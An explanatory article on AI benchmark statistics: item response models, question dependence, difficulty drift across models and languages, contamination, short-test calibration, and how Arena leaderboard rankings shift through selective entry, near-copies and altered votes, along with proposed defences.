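Here β is how easy the question is. If θ + β is 1, an AI model at a distance of 0.5 from the question has a 62% chance of answering correctly, and one at a distance of 2 has a 27% chance. Two AI models with the same overall ability can therefore do well on different questions. Rotating the map doesn't change the distances, so analysts interpret which points are close together and don't need to name the axes.

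Luo and colleagues fitted the map to the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH questions. Within many tasks, questions with the same correct answer grouped together. This was clearest in the Web of Lies task, where BgGPT got all 122 questions right when the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Both models had about 50% accuracy, so a single ability score would be nearly the same for both.

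The researchers estimated how much each model gained or lost depending on which answer was correct, then removed this effect to see how the rankings changed. A small Phi model and a larger DeepSeek model differed by only 14 right answers in total, but after the adjustment the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

As with style control on Arena, the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better, because the adjustment may also remove real differences in ability. In a separate test, the researchers ranked 17 models twice, first by the probabilities each model gave to the option letters and then by the probabilities it gave to the full text of the options. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, but the correlation fell to 0.88 after the researchers removed the effect of the letters from the first ranking.

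Adding the map to a fit that already allowed for each model's answer habits in each task reduced the log loss on hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332. The models therefore differed in ways that neither a single ability nor these habits explain, although the test covered only new combinations of the same models and questions.

### Questions that count twice

Local independence fails when questions share a passage, when one question is a copy of another, or when a model tends to choose answers in a certain position. The usual formulas then make a test seem more precise than it is.

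Suppose 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, with each group about one passage, and answers within a group correlate at 0.3 among systems of equal ability. The variance of the total score is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the answers were independent, as the formulas assume. The 100 questions therefore provide as much information as about 45 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be about 1.5 times as wide. If a benchmark contains every question twice and models always answer both copies the same way, the calculated interval will be only 71% of the correct width.

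Adding more abilities may not solve the problem. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions that remained related under all six structures they tried. Many models on the leaderboard are also near-copies of one another, so the same model can in effect be counted twice.

A preference for certain answer positions can look like a second ability. Ali gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. The second component followed the letter of the correct answer and was almost unrelated to the question's content. Much of this came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies to the original order. Without that model, the second eigenvalue fell from 49.9 to 35.0, which was within the range expected if the models differed in only one ability.

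Ali then counted a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in all four positions. The remaining evidence for a second ability was borderline, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of near-copies. The models could still differ in more than one ability, because the test had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a second ability half as strong as the first.

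Repeated runs of one model can have a similar problem. In 12 sets of runs where every answer had its own random seed, Ali found no detectable correlation between results on different questions. The results became correlated when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples. An evaluator who wants independent answers should therefore use a new seed for each one.

### How the choice of models creates a general factor

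A general factor can appear even if the skills have no common cause, because it depends on which models are in the data. In the four-model example, the correlation between coding and law is 0.49 because model D is bad at both. Without D, it is −0.50.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a similar reversal in real data. Across 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about stories) correlated at 0.50. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. They attribute the reversal to model size, since large models tend to beat small ones on both tests.

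Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured how the number of dimensions changes when only the stronger models remain. For k benchmarks whose correlation matrix has eigenvalues λ, the effective number of dimensions is

k² / Σλ²

This is 1 if all the benchmarks are perfectly correlated and k if none are correlated. On a set of 12 benchmarks, it was 2.1 for all 295 models and 4.8 for the stronger half. On LiveBench, it was 2.6 for all models and 4.7 for the stronger half, though that half had only 19 models.

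Some of this rise comes from selecting models with a high average, since those that are weak on one benchmark must be strong on another, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks. Noise also matters more when models' scores are close together. Even so, the general factor is probably less useful for choosing between leading models than its share of the variance in a broad sample suggests.

Model size explains only part of the general factor. When Kearns removed the part of each BBH task score that the number of parameters predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks also tend to correlate strongly when they cover models from many different years, because models released far apart in time rank the same way on almost any test.

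The remaining correlation has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the contingent case, the skills are separate, but companies work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases.

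Claude's strength in software and relative weakness in mathematics slightly favour the contingent explanation. So does Hardy and colleagues' finding that models tuned to follow instructions did better on the ability specific to instruction-following but worse on the one specific to MuSR. But the tuned models may also have differed from the others in other ways, so the tuning may not have caused these results.

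A better test would measure a skill that no company has trained its models for. If the deep explanation is right, models with a high general ability should do well on it anyway. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because they don't know what was in the training data.

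## Do question difficulties stay the same for new models?

Short tests and adaptive tests often score a new model using question difficulties estimated from older models' answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark a single difficulty for models released years apart. These methods rely on invariance, the assumption that item parameters such as difficulty don't depend on which model takes the test. Training a model for one skill violates this assumption, because it makes questions on that skill easier for that model than for others of the same general ability.

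### One question, two difficulties

Suppose two groups of models all have an ability of 1, but only the first group's training data included much French law. A question on French law might have a difficulty of 0 for the first group and 2 for the second, so their chances of a right answer are 73% and 27%. This difference in difficulty between groups of equal ability is called differential item functioning (DIF). A fit to equal numbers of models from both groups gives the question a difficulty of 1, which is wrong for both.

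If a ten-question test includes three such questions and the other seven have a difficulty of 1 for both groups, the first group gets 5.7 questions right on average and the second gets 4.3. Their fitted abilities are 1.28 and 0.72, a gap of about 97 Elo points, even though the groups are equally able.

A difference in average scores is not DIF, so the Mantel–Haenszel test first sorts the models into ability bands. In each band of n models, it counts those in the first group that pass the item (a) or fail it (b), and those in the second group that pass (c) or fail (d). It then combines the bands into one odds ratio, which is 1 if the item has no DIF:

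odds ratio = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* applied this test to 81 models and 398 HarmBench prompts, using three ability bands. Closed models averaged 78% and open models 51%, but the test flagged no prompts as harder for one group than for equally able models in the other. It flagged 13 prompts when comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models.

The number of flags fell from 13 to one when the researchers estimated separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Two models can have the same overall ability but handle these kinds of request differently, and a single score then makes individual prompts look biased. But the researchers estimated the separate abilities from the same prompts they were testing for bias, so the adjustment may also have removed real differences between the companies.

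### Predicting strong models from weaker ones

Evaluators most want to save money on the newest models, which are often stronger than any model in the calibration data. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested this case on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They chose 10% of each benchmark's questions and used the full results of 30 calibration models to predict other models' total scores. In one test the calibration models came from the whole range of scores. In another they came from the weaker half, and the predictions were for the top 30%. The errors are in percentage points (root mean square):

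| Method | Error, whole range | Error, weaker half | Pairs misordered, whole range | Pairs misordered, weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on carefully selected questions | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.5 | 11.3 | 11% | 27% |
| Item response method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Weighted average of one question per cluster | 4.9 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
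| Plain average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| AIPW, which corrects its own bias | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

The method that worked best on familiar models was one of the worst on stronger ones. Its error fell only to 8.6 points when the calibration models came from the bottom 70%, a range that ends where the tested group begins. Averaging the scores on randomly chosen questions beat every method except AIPW, whose lead was within the margin of error.

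The regressions probably failed because they had no examples of high scores. A regression learns how results on the short test translate into a full score. If no calibration model scored above 50%, it tends to pull its predictions back towards the scores it was fitted on. The selected questions also tend to be moderately difficult for the calibration models, so a much stronger model may get nearly all of them right.

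This experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about invariance. The *tinyBenchmarks* method is the only one in the table that uses fitted item parameters, and its error rose much less than the regressions' errors did. Its error could have risen because difficulties changed or because the estimates were poor for questions that almost every weak model had missed.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), an earlier and broader comparison, found the same pattern. It tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark and 50 questions for each new model. When the models were split at random, a simple regression on random questions reduced the plain average's error by 37%, compared with 30% for the *tinyBenchmarks* method. When the new models were the strongest, most methods did no better than the plain average.

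### How AIPW corrects itself

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted it from other areas of statistics. It starts with a random sample of n questions out of N and runs the new model on them. It then fits a regression that predicts the new model's result on a question from the older models' results on that question. Finally, it uses the predictions to adjust the sample average:

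estimate = s + (1 − n/N)(u − v)

Here s is the new model's actual accuracy on the sample, u is its average predicted accuracy on the other questions, and v is its average predicted accuracy on the sample.

Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 80% right. The regression predicts an average of 80% for those 100 and 77% for the other 900, which suggests the sample was slightly too easy. The estimate for all 1,000 questions is 80 + 0.9 × (77 − 80) = 77.3%. If the predictions were ten points too low on every question, both averages would drop by ten points and the estimate would stay the same.

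More generally, u and v tend to agree in a large random sample, however poor the predictions are. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls AIPW "safe" because a poor predictor makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it. This guarantee no longer applies if an evaluator picks the most informative questions instead of sampling at random.

The gain from AIPW depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual results on individual questions. The variance of the estimate falls by a fraction of at most about ρ². With a correlation of 0.4, the variance falls by at most about 16% and the typical error by about 8%. Evaluators most need help with models much stronger than the old ones, but old models' results predict those models' answers less well, so AIPW reduces the error less.

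### How far apart two models must be

Even when the calibration is sound, a short test may be too imprecise to rank two models. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which a short test puts two models in the right order at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, the best selection methods needed a gap of 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on the harder MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on GPQA. Most methods needed much larger gaps. On BIG-Bench Hard, the *tinyBenchmarks* method needed a gap of 16 points with ten questions, 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000.

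Careful selection helped most in the shortest tests. With ten MMLU questions, the *tinyBenchmarks* selection needed a gap of 12.5 points, compared with 20 for random selection. With 500 questions, both needed 2. On the three larger benchmarks, random selection was competitive with about 250 questions or more.

Models of the same size often score too close together for a short test to rank them. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no 25-question test could reliably rank models that close. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of 2 points to tell two models apart, which left 21% of the pairs unresolved.

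A high overall rank correlation can hide this problem because it includes many easy comparisons between strong and weak models. Yauney and colleagues also split their models at random into calibration and test groups, so the required gaps could be larger for a new model that is stronger than all the calibration models.

### The same questions in other languages

Translation is a useful test of which question parameters carry over, because the same models can answer every version. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models questions from Global MMLU in seven. Treating each of Global MMLU's six subject areas separately gave 53 response matrices. They fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL to each matrix, then compared how each pair of languages ranked the questions on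 each parameter. These are the average rank correlations:

| Parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1PL) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing floor (3PL) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (2PL and 3PL) | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Difficulty carried over moderately well, but discrimination hardly carried over at all. Estimation noise doesn't seem to explain the low figure for discrimination, because separate halves of the set of models gave similar values within each language. The result for the guessing floor is harder to interpret because MGSM's problems have no answer options, so a high floor probably means that even weak models can solve the problem.

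Unstable discrimination estimates matter for adaptive tests because the information formula squares discrimination. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the Global MMLU questions in one language and used them to rank new models in another. The median correlation was 0.88 under the 1PL, 0.78 under the 2PL and 0.73 under the 3PL. Most of the drop from the 1PL to the 2PL appeared even when they selected questions by the 2PL's difficulties alone, so the extra parameter also made the difficulties transfer less well. On MGSM, all three IRT models gave correlations of about 0.95.

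They also looked for individual questions whose difficulty had changed. In each comparison with English, they used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors to align the two scales, then tested the rest. On MGSM, 48% of the tested questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On Global MMLU, the share was 32% on average and 69% for Swahili. These percentages exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors had changed, the shares of all questions would be about 36% for MGSM and 24% on average for Global MMLU.

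The average shift in difficulty was large, at more than one logit. Because some questions became harder and others easier, many of these shifts cancel out on a long test, but they may not on a test of ten or twenty questions. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

Analysts can also attribute such changes to the models instead of the questions. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) assumed that a question is equally difficult in every language and gave each model a separate ability for each language and type of question. Across 13 languages and about 80 models, ability on culturally neutral questions was on average 0.79 logits lower in the local language than in English. On questions about local culture, models did better in the local language than this gap would predict in 98% of cases. They concluded that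 models often know more about a culture in its own language, but that their weaker command of the language hides this advantage.

Translation could produce some of the same pattern. The neutral questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local language. If translation makes questions a little harder, it lowers local-language results on the neutral questions and English results on the cultural ones, and both changes favour the paper's conclusion. Native speakers checked the translations of the cultural questions, which makes a large effect less likely. But we can't tell from the answers alone whether a question became harder or the models became less able, so the conclusion depends on assuming equal difficulty.

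### Questions that some models have already seen

Contamination, or training on the test questions, is one cause of differential item functioning (DIF). For example, when Kipnis and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama models on metabench, the models improved far more on the questions they were trained on than on a second set.

Suppose a model of ability 0 takes a test of 100 questions of difficulty 0 and has memorised 20 of them. It gets those 20 right and half of the other 80, for a total of 60. The Rasch fit gives it an ability of 0.41, which is about 70 Elo points too high.

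Contamination among the calibration models can also unfairly lower the rating of a model that never saw the question. Suppose a question with a true difficulty of 1 is calibrated on models of ability 0, half of which have memorised it. About 63% of them answer correctly, so the fit puts its difficulty at −0.55. A new model of ability 0 that hasn't memorised the question has only a 27% chance of answering correctly, and each miss on such a question lowers its rating too much because the question's difficulty is underestimated.

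A DIF test can find leaked questions only if other questions in the test have not leaked. A model that has memorised the whole test looks more able, so comparing it with models of similar estimated ability hides the leak. DIF also doesn't prove that a question leaked, because legitimate training on the same subject can make the question easier.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared. This measures a model's potential, whereas most customers want to know how it performs as released. It also requires access to fine-tune every model.

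Memorisation can lower a score as well. HarmBench's copyright prompts test whether a model will reproduce protected text. A model that never memorised the text can't reproduce it, so it can pass without a tendency to refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* suggests this is why the copyright prompts separate so clearly from the others.

### Near-copies as test-takers

The usual tests for DIF treat each model as an independent test-taker, but many models share a base model, training data or a developer. Suppose 100 calibration models come from ten families of ten, and answers to a question correlate at 0.5 within a family among models of equal ability. The 100 models then provide about as much information on that question's difficulty as 18 unrelated models would.

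In the comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic, one choice in Anthropic's training could affect all 11 of its models, and the test would count it as 11 pieces of evidence. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* acknowledges that this may have inflated the number of flagged prompts.

Related models can also make a short test look better than it is. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that predictions were most accurate for models whose answers resembled those of the calibration models. A random split usually puts related models in both the calibration and test groups, so it doesn't show how well a method would work on a model unlike those it was calibrated on.

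Bowyer and colleagues checked this by leaving out whole families, such as Qwen or Google's models, and predicting their scores from the remaining models. The best regression's error stayed at 1.9 points, while the error of the *tinyBenchmarks* method rose from 2.3 to 2.6. Other developers' fine-tuned versions of the missing models may have remained in the data. Even so, error rose much less for models from an unfamiliar family than for stronger models.

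### Keeping the difficulties up to date

Supporters of item response models can reply that test-makers have long dealt with changing difficulties, and that AI evaluators can use the same remedies. The most obvious is to refit often, adding each new generation of AI models to the calibration data. This improves the difficulty estimates for questions that all the old models missed. But a refit still gives each question one difficulty, so it averages over any difference between old and new models in how hard the question is, unless the analyst tests for one.

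A refit also moves the zero of the scale, so evaluators need linking items, questions they keep from one edition to the next. Suppose the linking items had an average difficulty of 0.3 in the old fit and −0.5 in the new one. Adding 0.8 to every new ability and difficulty puts them back on the old scale. A linking item that went from 1.0 to −1.8 is at −1.0 after this shift, two logits easier than before. The evaluator should check whether this question has leaked and leave it out of the link.

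This adjustment works only if most linking items have kept the same difficulty. If all of them leaked and became easier for new models by the same amount, the adjustment would count the leak as a gain in ability. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some linking items private.

To check the fit's prediction without relying on old difficulties, an evaluator can add a random sample of questions from the full benchmark to the short test and compare the new model's accuracy on that sample with the prediction. With 400 random questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points. That would easily reveal an error of 11 points, like those of the regressions on strong models, but not an error of 2 points. The evaluator can also use the same sample for an AIPW estimate without running the model on more questions.

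When a new model may be stronger than all its predecessors, it is safer to estimate its benchmark score from several hundred random questions than from a few dozen selected ones. Selected questions are more useful for following a training run or comparing variants of a familiar model, because the models being tested are more similar to the calibration models and evaluators need to run many short tests.

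## How easily do rankings shift with selective entry and altered votes?

Fresh calibration data can correct question difficulties that have drifted, but it can't correct results that someone has selected or altered. Rating methods treat each model's results as a fair sample of its performance. Companies have a reason to skew this sample because customers and investors read the rankings. A company can test many versions of a model and enter only the one that scored best. People who want a model to win can also vote for it regardless of how good its answers are.

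### The best of several equal versions

Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model, all with a true rating of 1,500, and releases the version with the highest measured rating. Each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the released version's measured rating will be about 15 points too high on average. On Arena in November 2026, 15 points separated first place from fourth.

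The overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as votes accumulate:

| Equal versions tested | Standard error of 10 (about 1,200 votes each) | Standard error of 5 (about 4,800 votes each) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

New votes correct the overstatement, because a version that was lucky in testing is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. If the released version collects as many new votes as it had in testing and its rating uses both sets, the overstatement halves. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that it disappears if the rating uses only the new votes.

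### Private tests on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies were doing this kind of testing on Arena, where they could test unnamed versions and withdraw any they didn't want to release. The researchers counted 27 such versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten by Google. The counts are approximate because the researchers had to infer who had made each version. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

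A summary box in the paper puts the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points, far more than the 15 calculated above. The main text gives a smaller figure, about 50 points from 20 versions. Both are larger than the figures in the table because the simulated versions were not equally good. An appendix estimates the gain from N versions as

gain ≈ √(true spread² + standard error²) × √(2 ln N)

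and uses a true spread of 20 points (one standard deviation) as an example. With 3,000 votes per version, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the formula gives 51 points for 20 versions. The last factor is too high for small N, and an exact calculation gives 39. To gain 100 points on average from ten versions, the two sources of variation together would need a standard deviation of about 65 points.

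On average, about 36 of the 39 points would be a real improvement over a typical version, and luck would add fewer than 4. Arena relied on this distinction in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, where it called the simulated spread arbitrary and estimated that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it added that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job.

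A company that tests 27 versions has an advantage over one that tests a single version, even if their typical models are equally good, though Arena is right that a large gain would mostly reflect versions that voters prefer. Arena first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. This answer disappointed Willison, an independent commentator. The policy doesn't remove the advantage, because the company can look at the private scores before deciding which version to release.

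The version that voters judge may also differ from the one that customers get. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference, and Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version and tightened its rules.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to test the effect of chance. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that this was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped, but a company that reports only the higher score still benefits from the noise. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the versions probably differed in quality.

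### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A company whose models appear in more battles sees more of Arena's prompts and can use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8%, and said the true share was 40.9%. Most of this gap arises because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight ones brings the paper's figure to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

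To see how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared their answers with Llama-3.1-8B's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise in win rate equals about 204 Elo points on this test, with no gain in general knowledge. Arena objected that a language model judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. It does show that training on Arena data can improve results on similar prompts without improving them elsewhere. In a sample of Arena prompts sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 also appeared word for word in January.

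The paper also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on prompts from when it was active. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the mix of tasks changed halfway through. Withdrawing one model at that point changed the final ranking, even though each model's ability on each kind of task stayed the same.

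### Arena's current rules

Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, lets any company test several versions of a model privately if Arena has the capacity. Arena gives the results only to the company, which can withdraw a version at any time. If the company releases a version it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it collects enough votes after the release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the score from appearing.

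In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to require 2,000 fresh votes when a company tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are required or whether votes from before the release still count. If they do, a version rated 15 points too high after 1,200 private votes would still be about 6 points too high after 2,000 fresh ones.

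Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, suggesting three. The policy includes neither measure. Publishing the number of versions tested would be a useful compromise, since readers could then estimate how much luck raised a published score.

### Entering copies openly

A company can also benefit from chance without private tests by publicly entering several near-copies of its model. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters six near-copies instead, it has six of the 15 models, and its chance rises to 40%.

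Hays and colleagues simulated entering extra copies of a model, treating Arena's published ratings from January 2026 as the models' true abilities. Votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so any gain came from chance. One extra copy raised the best rank of some models by seven places or more. Gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, and for models whose ratings were close to those of several others.

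A proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models in advance. No model can then receive a higher score than one its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,510 and the second 1,525, both receive 1,510. If the scores are reversed, they don't change. The company's best score is therefore the first copy's score, and the second copy gives it no extra chance of a higher one.

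When companies rank their models correctly, this rule never increases the largest error in the scores. But a company may not know which of its models is better, or may rank them wrongly on purpose. It might, for example, rank its open-weight model above its closed one so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open one's score. Hays and colleagues therefore also propose applying the company's order only where confidence intervals overlap, so that enough votes can override it.

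### How few votes decide first place

Even when nobody cheats, first place can depend on a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* *Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential ones and refits the ratings to check the result:

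| Source of the votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

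The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote pulls on a rating in proportion to y − p, the result minus the prediction. The size of this difference is 0.9 for a loss that the fit gave a 10% chance, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match. But for a model with 5,000 battles, removing two such unlikely losses raises the rating by only about a third of a point, so the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, must have been almost level.

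MT-bench was the most robust of these sources, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. But it also covers only six models, and rankings with wider gaps between models are harder to change, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the experts helped. The problem also occurs outside AI. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team in a Bradley–Terry ranking.

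These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result is a good reason to ignore a lead of less than a point, but it doesn't show that the rest of the ranking is unreliable.

### Removing, reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended this method in May 2026 to votes that someone reverses or adds. Reversing a vote removes a win for one model and adds one for the other, so it has about twice the effect of removing it. These are the changes that their method needed to replace the leader:

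| Source of the votes | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 | 46 | More than 5% of all votes |

The method doesn't always find the smallest set. It needed five removals on Chatbot Arena, where Huang and colleagues needed two, so the true minimums may be lower.

Reversing thirty targeted votes on Chatbot Arena lowered Kendall's τ with the original ranking to about 0.985, which means that around 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Reversing thirty random votes left τ close to 1.

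Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other by more than their confidence intervals. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two. Taking confidence intervals into account therefore makes rankings harder to change, but 19 votes is still only about 0.03% of the 57,477 total.

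Removing a whole model can have a larger effect. Deleting the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. A site can therefore reorder its ranking without altering any vote, by choosing which models to include.

### Why votes on other models matter

A model's rating can change without new votes on it, because a Bradley–Terry fit makes every model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Suppose A has met only B, and each has won 50 of their 100 battles. Then 50 = 100 × P(A beats B), so A and B must have the same rating. If new votes for B over C raise B's rating, A's rating rises by the same amount.

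A model can also gain a place when votes on a pair that doesn't include it lower a rival's rating. If models A, B and C each meet the other two 100 times, B might beat A 52–48 while both beat C 60–40. B then has 112 wins and A has 108, so B leads A by 9 rating points. If ten people who preferred B to C vote for C instead, B drops to 102 wins and A leads B by 14 points, though A's record is unchanged.

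Copies of a third model can have the same effect. In this example, B beats A 55–45, A beats C 65–35 and B beats C 60–40. Total wins decide the order here, as in a Borda count, so B leads A 115 to 110. Each added copy of C that gets the same results gives A another 65 wins and B another 60. Two added copies put A ahead, 240 to 235, although B still beats A head-to-head. The order changes only because the results break additivity. If the results fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the copies would leave the ratings unchanged.

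### Manipulating 100,000 Arena votes

In November 2026, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how far such changes could move each of 55 models in a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. They tried dishonest votes, copies of other models, and honest votes on prompts from a category that favours the target model. They limited the added votes or battles to 10,000, about 10% of the total, and the copies to ten:

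| Type of manipulation | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| Dishonest votes, each chosen by recalculating the ratings | 20 places |
| Dishonest votes, chosen by a simple rule | 15 places |
| Copies of another model | 15 places |
| Prompts from a favourable category | 15 places |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | 45 places |

The largest rises are not typical. Copies of other models usually moved the target by one to seven places, and combining copies and prompts moved only nine models by more than ten. Dishonest votes raised 23 models by more than ten places when the researchers recalculated the ratings for each vote. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. As in Hays and colleagues' simulation, the easiest models to move had many others just above them.

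These numbers are much higher than the handful of votes in the perturbation studies, partly because moving a model 15 places means overtaking many others, while replacing a leader that is almost tied takes very few votes. Outsiders also can't delete or reverse other people's votes or choose which models Arena shows them.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of altered votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text ranking had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, so 10% would be more than 900,000 votes. Its smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are easier to manipulate. The researchers didn't test their findings on the live site. Their main results also assume that dishonest voters know which models they are judging and that no filter removes their votes.

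Some shifts of this kind occur without manipulation. In the same data, including or excluding one company's family of models moved other models by up to four places relative to each other. Randomly removing the same number of battles explained some of these shifts but not all.

### Defences

Each type of manipulation needs a different defence. To counter dishonest votes, Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in, looking for accounts whose votes consistently help one model, and limiting how many battles a user can view without voting. Arena already drops users whose votes look arbitrary. These checks work less well when many people each cast a few dishonest votes or one person mixes dishonest votes with honest ones.

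A site can limit the effect of copies by refusing to list many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models, so that results among weak models matter less. This cut the largest rise a model gained from copies of other models from 15 places to eight, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Skewed prompts are harder to deal with because the votes on them are honest. A site can sort prompts into groups and give each group a fixed weight, so that thousands of extra prompts in one language don't increase that language's influence. But someone has to choose the groups, and a manipulator can pick a category that those groups don't separate. When Fleisig and colleagues grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of language, favourable prompts still raised some models by up to 14 places.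 Fixed weights also don't reflect how often users ask for each kind of help.
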